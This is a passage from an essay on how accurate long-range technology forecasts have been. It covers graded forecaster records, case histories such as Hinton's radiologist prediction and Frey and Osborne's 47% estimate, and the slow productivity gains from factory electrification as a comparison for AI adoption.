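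These problems are worse for Sparks-style claims. When Ronen Eldan said there was no way the world would not change, he gave no date, measure or probability. Mullins accepted only forecasts with a clear time frame, so she would have had to exclude his. The graded collections are therefore most informative about forecasters who made checkable predictions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political forecasting. He asked experts for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare their forecasts with random guessing. Tetlock has said that accuracy declined towards chance five years out, but the published scores show a smaller decline. In the figures Muehlhauser quotes from Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts' probabilities were off by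 an average of about 15 percentage points for short-term questions and 16 for long-term ones. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in short-term outcomes and 13% in long-term ones, but most of the "long-term" questions looked only three to five years ahead.

Some of Tetlock's questions, such as whether a state's borders would change, looked as far as 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, many of which had since come due. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article by the same team, says the results undercut the common generalisations that specialists in world politics struggle to beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. This is the best evidence that forecasting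 over decades is possible. But it concerns things that change slowly, where a forecaster can often do well by expecting little change, and a Sparks-style claim predicts rapid, large change.

### Fine or poor?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Critics often reply that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test this, he commissioned the firm Arb Research in 2022 to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb used only their nonfiction, and found hundreds of predictions in 475 files covering about a third of that work.

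Arb graded each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, left out the ambiguous ones and near misses and looked at predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Of these, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad, especially since his successes included predicting that there would be no time travel. But he was impressed by Asimov, who said in 1964 that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. Karnofsky also pointed out that forecasters can be badly overconfident and still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true, a distinction that is useful when judging Kahn and Wiener.

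The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. Only three had made enough precise predictions for him to calculate the percentage they got right: Michio Kaku (3%), Ray Kurzweil (7%) and Patrick Dixon (10%). He thought most futurists knew little about the subjects they discussed and relied on one or two big ideas, such as unending exponential growth. He found better records among people with deep knowledge of a field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, but he picked these people from memory because they had done well.

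Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they graded different people. Luu accepts that the three science fiction writers would beat his futurists even if near misses counted against them. The rest of the disagreement comes from the grading rules. The table shows how changing only the rule affects the results for the same forecasts.

| Forecasts | More generous rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
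| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, graded by Hines | 74% if near misses count | 49% if they do not |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, from Karnofsky's figures | 44% if ambiguous cases and near misses drop out | 37% if they count as wrong |
| Yegge's nine predictions of 2004, graded by Luu | 78–89% for being broadly right | 50% as written |
| Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, discussed by Luu | 12% of all votes were "true" | 3% had an average vote that rounds to "true" |

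The Kurzweil figures come from volunteers who rated 105 predictions on a five-point scale. Karnofsky used the total number of votes for each rating and concluded that Kurzweil's record was somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that volunteers could skip any prediction, so the totals are a poor guide to the share of predictions that came true. The objection is fair, but Luu's own method scores Kurzweil harshly. If two of three raters choose "true" and the third cannot decide, the average rounds to "weakly true".

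Kurzweil's admirers grade his predictions far more generously than Luu does. An article by his associate Peter Diamandis gave him 86% for accuracy, but Luu graded the list that the article cited and gave him 7%.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as a prediction. Luu found that Arb had marked as right a passage in which Asimov only asked whether computers might make professional sport less interesting. Luu would not have graded that passage, or a statement that something "may well" happen. Arb acknowledged that the predictions were usually very vague. Its grades are at least partly reproducible, though agreement between graders does not make a vague prediction more precise. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade predictions from one Asimov article, and it gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out.

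Luu is right that these percentages cannot support much confidence in forecasts about AI. But his own percentages don't fairly measure how useful a forecast is, because under strict grading a prediction that was slightly off scores the same as a fantasy. An investor who needs a date should grade strictly, but a government deciding whether to prepare for something might reasonably give credit for a near miss.

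### Feasibility and social consequences

Comparing different kinds of forecast within one collection is safer than comparing collections, because the same graders applied the same rule to both. Arb recorded whether each prediction was about what technology could do or about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for all predictions and for the purely technological ones, so subtraction gives the rest:

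| Writer | What technology could do | Technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |
| All three | 51% (110 of 216) | 35% (61 of 173) |

All three writers did better on technology than on social predictions. If ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong, the overall gap shrinks from 16 points to 11, with 42% of technology predictions correct against 31% of social ones. Of these studies, this one most directly compares predictions of what is feasible with predictions of social consequences. But it covers only three writers, most of the predictions are Clarke's, and the social ones may simply have been bolder.

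In Mullins's collection, technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic ones 18%, the lowest rate of any subject. But over half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which generally did worse than trend extrapolation, and most had little to do with the effects of any particular invention. Population forecasts did best, at 41%, so at least some social trends were no harder to predict than technology, perhaps because populations, like the borders in Tetlock's work, change slowly.

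Muehlhauser had suggested a similar pattern some years earlier in a blog post, *Futurism's Track Record*. He thought futurists were far better than educated opinion at judging what would become feasible, but were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which products would succeed commercially. He presented this as his impression after reading many old predictions and said that a systematic survey would be nice to have, though people often repeat it as a finding. Arb's figures give some support to the contrast between feasibility and social effects. They do not show that people have little ability to predict social effects, because nobody knows what score an uninformed guess would have earned.

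His remark about dates appears to conflict with Mullins's finding that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But her finding does not rule out a bias towards optimism, because she could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened. Of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, 236 came true at some date, 152 of them within the permitted window. The 187 that had not come true had no date to compare, and they presumably include the most over-optimistic forecasts.

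Nearly everything on Albright's list is an invention, so it covers little about social effects. But a few items depended on what people would want. In *the future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) looked back at Kahn and Wiener's work and wrote that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible "but we don't want them". That forecast would be marked right on feasibility but wrong as a description of everyday life.

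## Case histories of predicted upheavals in work and culture

The history of a single forecast can show which step failed between a demonstration and a changed society, whereas a success rate shows only how often forecasters were right. The best-known predictions about work and culture failed at several of these steps, though parts of some came true.

### Films instead of school books

In 1913 Thomas Edison told a newspaper interviewer that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools". He said that film could teach every branch of human knowledge and that "our school system will be completely changed inside of ten years". Film was already a proven invention, and in the interview, *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, he compared its place in the lives of the poor to that of the five-cent trolley car. NYU's *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* attributes his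 enthusiasm partly to his financial stake in film.

In the same interview, Edison also predicted that great actors would stay at home while their films travelled, because a film rehearsed for three months would be better than a touring company's performance. He concluded that film would revolutionise both education and drama, and he was broadly right about drama. Film was easier to adopt as entertainment, where a viewer only had to buy a ticket, than in education, where a school would have had to buy equipment and replan its lessons.

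Edison wrote in 1921, in a passage later published in *Moving Pictures and the Arts* (1948), "When educators failed to respond I lost interest." He then predicted that textbooks would last another ten years. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* traces another version of the prediction to 1922 and describes it as one of many. The prediction failed because educators did not adopt film, and Edison responded by moving the deadline.

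### Chess, theorems and all human work

In December 1955 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell conceived the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* describes it as the program usually regarded as the birth of AI. According to Swarthmore's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the researchers listed the program as a co-author when they tried to publish the results, and the Journal of Symbolic Logic would not print the article.

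In 1958 Simon and Newell wrote that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected such machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future". They made this Sparks-style claim 65 years before GPT-4 and, unlike the Microsoft team, set deadlines. AGIRecord, a website that catalogues AI predictions, quotes the most famous of their four ten-year forecasts: "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.

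In 1968, the deadline set by the 1958 forecast, the best chess programs still played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the forecast. By a strict standard, the predicted computer proof of an important theorem took 68 years, until the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, though a lenient judge could accept earlier and less important computer proofs.

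Deep Blue could do little except play chess, so its victory did not support Simon's broader forecast, made in 1965, that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Four decades after that deadline, they still cannot. The forecast failed because machines lacked general capability, and adoption had little to do with it.

The University of Alberta's *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov's defeat, blames Simon and Newell's 1958 error on a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is. It also contains a better forecast, that Kasparov might hold out for a few more years but people would inevitably lose. By then forecasters could extrapolate from decades of steady improvement in chess programs, a record Simon and Newell had lacked.

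Simon also made a good but much less famous forecast about society. In a 1960 essay, he predicted that routine jobs would decline because computers have an advantage in work that can be reduced to rules. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, point out that economists confirmed this in 2003 by showing that jobs made up largely of routine tasks had been disappearing since 1980. Simon gave no date, and he started from the kind of task that suits a computer rather than from one impressive result.

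### The radiologists

At a 2016 machine learning conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near?* also quotes his next remark, which retellings often omit: "It might be ten years", a deadline that has now passed too.

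Hinton was confident because deep learning had recently become very good at classifying images, and reading images is the best-known part of a radiologist's job. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the argument seemed compelling and that neither of the other AI pioneers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

Yet the profession has grown. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the average salary for radiologists in the United States reached $571,000 in 2025.

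In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. The correction is reasonable but concedes a lot, because a forecast about one task is a much weaker claim than his earlier advice to stop training radiologists.

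Radiologists do use AI. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and in some cases draft an interpretation. But radiologists still have to check the output. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told Imaging Technology News, in *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), that detection tools can even slow them down, because someone has to work out which findings are false.

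Faster work does not necessarily reduce the number of workers either. Suppose AI lets each radiologist read 30% more scans. If doctors also order 30% more scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. A forecast of employment therefore requires a forecast of demand, which Hinton did not give.

A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Hinton may have been right about the direction of change, but that is little comfort to those people.

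### Hours and jobs in the whole economy

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold by 2030. He based this on extrapolated economic growth rather than a demonstration, at a time when many people thought the rapid progress of the nineteenth century was over. Such a rise takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year over a century, though the forecast sounds extravagant for a year of depression. You On AI Field Guide's *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* reports that it has come true.

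Keynes's forecast about hours was more tentative than most retellings suggest. He thought that people would need some work to be content even when the economy hardly required it, so they would share out what was left. "Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week may put off the problem," he wrote. With four years to go until 2030, the end of his forecast period, a normal full-time week in rich countries is still more than twice that long.

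Keynes was right about growth, but the reorganisation of work that he expected to follow from it did not happen. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* notes that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. This may explain why people on ordinary wages did not cut their hours, but not why the well-off, who could most easily have afforded a fifteen-hour week, rarely chose one. Presumably many people preferred more income to more leisure, a preference Keynes had underestimated.

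In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", its word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to bring almost unlimited production with less and less human labour, and feared that people would lose their work rather than choose leisure. It believed that cybernation was already breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

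The committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, and unemployment that had stayed at or above 5.5%. By its count, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 through its own efforts. The committee declined to predict an exact pace, but said that if cybernation proved as effective in services as many experts expected, the private sector would create no significant number of jobs "in coming years".

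Unemployment fell below 4% within two years. The memorandum cites 69 million jobs in the American economy, and by 2010 there were about twice as many. The committee had treated a few years of fast productivity growth and slack demand as the start of a new era. The machines spread, but higher output did not lead to a lasting shortage of jobs.

Some readers have defended the memorandum as early rather than wrong. Work's New Age (2014), a blog about employment, argued that the worst effects of automation might still come and that there was no good reason to expect full employment this century. By 2022 American unemployment was 3.7%, which most economists would regard as full employment or close to it.

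### Forty-seven per cent of American jobs

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) made the most influential estimate of the next wave of concern, putting 47% of American employment at high risk of computerisation over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". New Statesman reports that President Barack Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England adopted its method.

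Frey and Osborne began with a workshop in Oxford, where they and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations. They then trained an algorithm to predict these judgements from nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They called the risk high if this probability was at least 70%.

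The headline number is sensitive to that threshold. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculated that 64% of jobs would be at high risk with a threshold of 50%, but only 31% with a threshold of 90%. They also doubted some of the workshop's original judgements, such as classing accountants and auditors as fully automatable even though their work includes interviewing staff and interpreting how well an organisation is doing.

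In 2018 Osborne and Frey replied to critics that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They said they had estimated what technology could do, without estimating how quickly change would come. The original paper contains such a disclaimer, but it also describes occupations with a high probability of automation as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which most readers would call a prediction.

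They also compared their figure with the decline of farming, which employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. The comparison makes 47% believable over a century, but it gives no reason to expect a similar decline within twenty years. As evidence that their algorithm had been right about waiters, they cited the opening of a single restaurant chain that had none. The chain shows that a restaurant can open without waiters, but it reveals little about the future of the occupation.

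Later employment figures give the study modest support at best. Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 11% in the others. Once they accounted for whether a job was routine, as economists had done for years, the risk scores added nothing useful. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn’t Happen* (2022) reports a weak correlation, 0.26, between risk scores and job losses up to 2021. The number of insurance underwriters, rated among the most at risk, had grown by 16%.

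Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, checked employment in 70 of the occupations from 2019 to 2024. It fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. The high-risk group includes models, the people who pose for photographs, whose employment rose by 131%. Without them, the group's average fall would have been about 6%. The number of telemarketers halved. The sample is small and the pandemic falls in the middle of the period, so these figures cannot show that automation caused the losses.

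The scores seem to have been of some use in predicting which jobs would do worse, but they gave almost no guidance on how much work would disappear in the first decade. The second decade ends in 2033, so the longer version of the forecast is still unresolved.

### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars had strongly influenced Frey and Osborne. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers could not do, because it was hard to imagine discovering the rules a driver follows. Six years later Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous. Frey and Osborne argued that truck driving would "soon be automated".

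Levy and Murnane had underestimated the technology, partly because engineers did not have to write down all the rules if a system could learn from data. But the 2010 demonstration was also a poor guide to timing. By 2026 driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but people still drove the great majority of the world's taxis and lorries.

Reliability was the main obstacle to turning the demonstration into a product. Even a very low error rate leads to accidents over millions of trips, and a car cannot undo a mistake and try again. Companies also had to get regulators' permission and build up their services city by city. The forecast was right about the direction of change for taxis, but wrong that self-driving trucks would come soon.

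### Did automation change after 1999?

Looking at all occupations is a better test of the 2010s alarm about automation than looking at single ones, which can mislead. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) reasoned that if a new kind of technology were driving automation, it should affect different kinds of job from the old one. They collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for what best predicted the reported levels of automation.

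Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The best 25 of 251 ordinary job features explained about 55%, and the vulnerability scores added little to them. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, a feature more typical of assembly lines than of jobs suited to AI.

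The best predictors of automation did not change over the twenty years, and the average reported level of automation did not change significantly. Jobs that became more automated did not on average gain or lose pay or employment. The only clear change was that jobs had acquired more of the features associated with automation. Scholl and Hanson concluded that there was no sign yet of a revolution.

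In *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledges one serious weakness in the ratings. Experts may have become harder to impress as machines improved. If a job that counted as highly automated in 1999 seemed only moderately so in 2019, automation could have increased greatly without showing up in the ratings.

The paper also overstates its case in claiming that workers have little to fear even if a revolution comes. Two decades of gradual automation cannot show what a sudden change would do to wages. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to the Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had made little difference. Those years include only the beginning of the widespread use of language models. The study is good evidence that the predicted upheaval had not begun by 2019, when six candidates in a Democratic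 presidential debate discussed the threat of automation.

### Forecasts that were too timid

Forecasters have also underestimated change, sometimes in the same document in which they overestimated it. In the interview about school books, Edison doubted that talking pictures would displace silent ones, and within two decades they had. The pessimists whom Keynes attacked in 1930 thought that the era of great economic growth was over, and they were far more wrong about income than he was about working hours.

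In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. The internet already worked and was spreading fast, but he doubted that its adoption would change the economy much. Because he set a date and a standard of comparison, his mistake is easier to see than those of vaguer doubters from the same years, whose reputations did not suffer.

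Frey and Osborne underestimated the potential for automation in some jobs and overestimated it in others. They thought computers would struggle with creative and social intelligence, so they gave writers a 4% chance of being automatable and mathematicians 5%. AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Broady and colleagues cite research on how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which found that writing, editing and programming were among the kinds of work to which AI was most applicable. Frey and Osborne gave forklift drivers and similar operators a 93% chance, but the number of these workers grew by 28% between 2019 and 2024.

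Their low scores were a bad forecast of what AI could do, but so far they have not been wrong about employment. The number of writers rose by 4% over those five years and the number of editors fell by 1%. AI may be able to do much of a job long before employers need fewer people to do it, as happened with radiology.

### What famous failures can show

These cases are famous mainly because they make good stories, so they are not a sound basis for calculating a failure rate. AGIRecord's entry for the chess forecast has a section on why the forecast is considered incorrect, as expected in a list of failed predictions. If a collector picked the fifty most embarrassing forecasts out of a thousand, the list would look much the same whether 100 or 900 of the thousand had failed.

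Bold forecasts are also more likely to become famous, and more likely to fail. Hanson complained that his and Scholl's paper had received no media attention, while predictions of an automation revolution kept appearing at the same rate. People can also forget successful forecasts because they come to seem obvious, as Simon's prediction of a decline in routine office jobs did after the decline had happened.

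The selection matters less when these cases are used to identify how forecasts can fail. A forecast can fail because the predicted general capability does not arrive, as with Simon's, or at a much later stage, as with Keynes's, when people became richer but kept working. A forecaster who has thought only about the technology will miss most of these possibilities. However, the cases cannot be used to estimate how likely each kind of failure is.

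Many of these forecasters, or their defenders, have said the forecasts were wrong about the date but right about the direction. Whether that is a good excuse depends on who relied on the forecast. Someone choosing a medical speciality in 2016 needed to know about the next few decades, and a government considering a guaranteed income in 1964 needed to know whether mass unemployment was close. An engineer deciding whether computer chess was worth a career could accept a long delay.

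If every unfulfilled forecast can be excused as late, no forecast can ever fail. A sensible test is whether the thing predicted has kept getting closer. Chess programs improved for decades before 1997, so it is fair to call Simon and Newell's chess forecast late. Hinton's prediction only partly passes this test. AI has steadily taken on more of the work of reading images, but the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic has grown, while his advice implied it would fall.

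## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took

Several of the famous failed forecasts did come true, but decades late. Economic history gives some idea of how long such delays last and what causes them. The best-studied case is the electrification of American factories, where electric motors worked in the 1880s but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

The economist Paul David made this case famous in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", in which he wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from the first light bulb and power stations as people in 1990 were from the first memory chips and microprocessors. Pethokoukis (2023) recounts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* that only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, two decades after Edison's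 light bulb.

### From shafts to motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories worked before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

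At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. During the 1890s, some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which engineers called group drive. The last step was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It became the usual method only around the 1920s.

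Cheaper energy was a minor benefit. Fuel or electricity made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so cutting coal use by a quarter, a typical saving with group drive, lowered a factory's total costs by less than 1%. Owners gained more from removing the shafts, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, but later national figures also show a large improvement.

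| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power for factory machinery, but output per hour had grown no faster over the previous decade than in the decade before, and output per unit of capital was still falling. Over the next decade output per hour rose by 72%. Anyone judging electricity by factory productivity in 1919, 36 years after its probable first use in a factory, would have seriously underestimated it.

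David blamed the delay mainly on old factories that still worked. Suppose a unit costs $80 to make in an old factory that the owner has already paid for. An electric factory would cut the running cost to $65 but add $25 a unit for new buildings and machines, for a total of $90, so the owner does better to keep the old factory. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way and will choose an electric one. On these invented figures, electrification proceeds only as fast as firms build new factories or old ones wear out.

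Factory electrification also required changes in machinery, power supply and expertise. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive. Cheap power from utilities became widely available only in the 1910s, and until then most factories with motors generated their own electricity. David added that architects and engineers had to work out the details of the new design for many industries and places, and that training enough people to do this took time.

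Electricity might have raised productivity in less than forty years if labour had become expensive earlier, say in 1905. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. But they identify expensive labour as a second cause besides electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and reorganise work, and high investment in the 1920s gave them the chance to build new plants.

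Not every new source of power requires a new kind of factory. Devine notes that when manufacturers moved from water to steam, they kept their shafts, belts and layouts. A forecaster who uses electricity as a guide to AI is assuming that AI's main benefits, like electricity's, depend on redesigning work.

### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, which seemed to support David's comparison with electricity. Pethokoukis attributes the delay partly to missing inventions such as the web and online commerce, and partly to the time businesses needed to learn how to use computers. But growth later slowed again, so the comparison was a better guide to the boom's arrival than to its length.

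Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that part of the delay is an error of measurement. Economists estimate growth in total factor productivity as

growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour).

Measured productivity is a poor guide when firms are building things that nobody counts as output or capital, such as new procedures, trained staff and reorganised departments. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces 100 units a year. Ten employees spend a year redesigning the firm's work around a new technology, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the redesign may be worth as much as the ten missing units. The next year all 100 employees return to their usual jobs and produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement because the firm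 is also using an asset that the statistics leave out. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated this hidden investment from stock market values. When a firm's market value exceeds the replacement cost of its recorded assets, and the excess grows with its spending on computers, they treat the excess as a sign of the training and reorganisation that went with the computers. They calculated that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which implies that the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, so it would overestimate hidden investment during a bubble.

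The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret in a technology's early years. A useless technology would also lower measured productivity at first, because firms would waste effort on it. The two cases look different only when the gains arrive or fail to arrive. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the effect of AI was small but growing, and they acknowledged that growth might instead be slow because the promise of the new technology was unfounded.

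Even when a technology raises output, workers may not benefit for a long time. The same paper cites "Engels' pause", about half a century during the British industrial revolution when industry advanced but wages stagnated.

### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier version of the paper reported an average of 47 years and a median of 35, so a minority of very long delays raises the average.

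The lags are estimates from a model. Use of a technology tends to grow fastest just after a country adopts it, so a country where growth is still steep probably started late. In the 2008 version, Comin and Hobijn discarded almost a third of their 1,278 estimates because those estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

Newer technologies have spread faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The average adoption lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before digital technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers,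 six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks.

This trend does not justify predicting a lag of only a year or two for AI. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, although both are fairly recent. The lags also depend on when the count starts. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954, but 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, when most of the development was over. For AI, the count could start with the Logic Theorist in 1955 or with ChatGPT in 2022.

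A country can adopt a technology in this sense before the technology has changed much there. American factories probably began to use electricity in 1883, a year after it first went on sale, so by this measure the United States had almost no adoption lag. The productivity gains still took until the 1920s. Fink and colleagues also measured how intensively countries used a technology after adopting it, and found that developing economies averaged only about 53% of the level in advanced ones. Newer technologies have clearly reached countries sooner, but that is weaker evidence that countries also reorganise around them faster.

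### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that the speed of AI research is a poor guide to how soon AI will affect society. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. They present this as their median outcome but give no probabilities. They call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

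Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can have serious consequences. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply by the AI Futures Project, quotes their review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In another example, a tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety already limits how quickly AI is adopted in such work, often through regulation.

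As Narayanan points out, AI often has to learn by doing real tasks. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself in hours, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because each improvement had to be safe enough to allow the next round of driving. Clinical trials of new medicines are similarly limited. They often take 10–15 years and thousands of patients, and a more intelligent model does not by itself make disease progress faster.

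In a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul on 9 July 2026, Narayanan applied the argument to software, where workers have adopted AI unusually quickly. He divided diffusion into early adoption and slower adaptation, in which organisations restructure, and said that adaptation had not really started even in software. According to *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI does that third ten times faster and nothing else changes, a project that took 100 days takes 70.

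In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are less cautious in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they apply their thesis even to self-improving AI because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. Narayanan still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. But without a clear account of what would count as a discontinuity, the framework is hard to refute, because its defenders could call any rapid change an exception.

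One of his reasons for doubting such a break now looks weak. In July he said language models seemed nowhere close to the famous leaps of human scientific creativity, except perhaps in narrow areas such as Erdős problems. The proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis followed within months, though in both cases a computer could check the answer.

### Reasons to expect a faster spread

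Factory owners had to buy motors, wiring and often a new building before they got the full benefit of electricity. Most people can use a chatbot on a phone or laptop they already own, over an existing network. This removes one of the main causes of the delay David described, but firms still need to retrain people and change how they make decisions.

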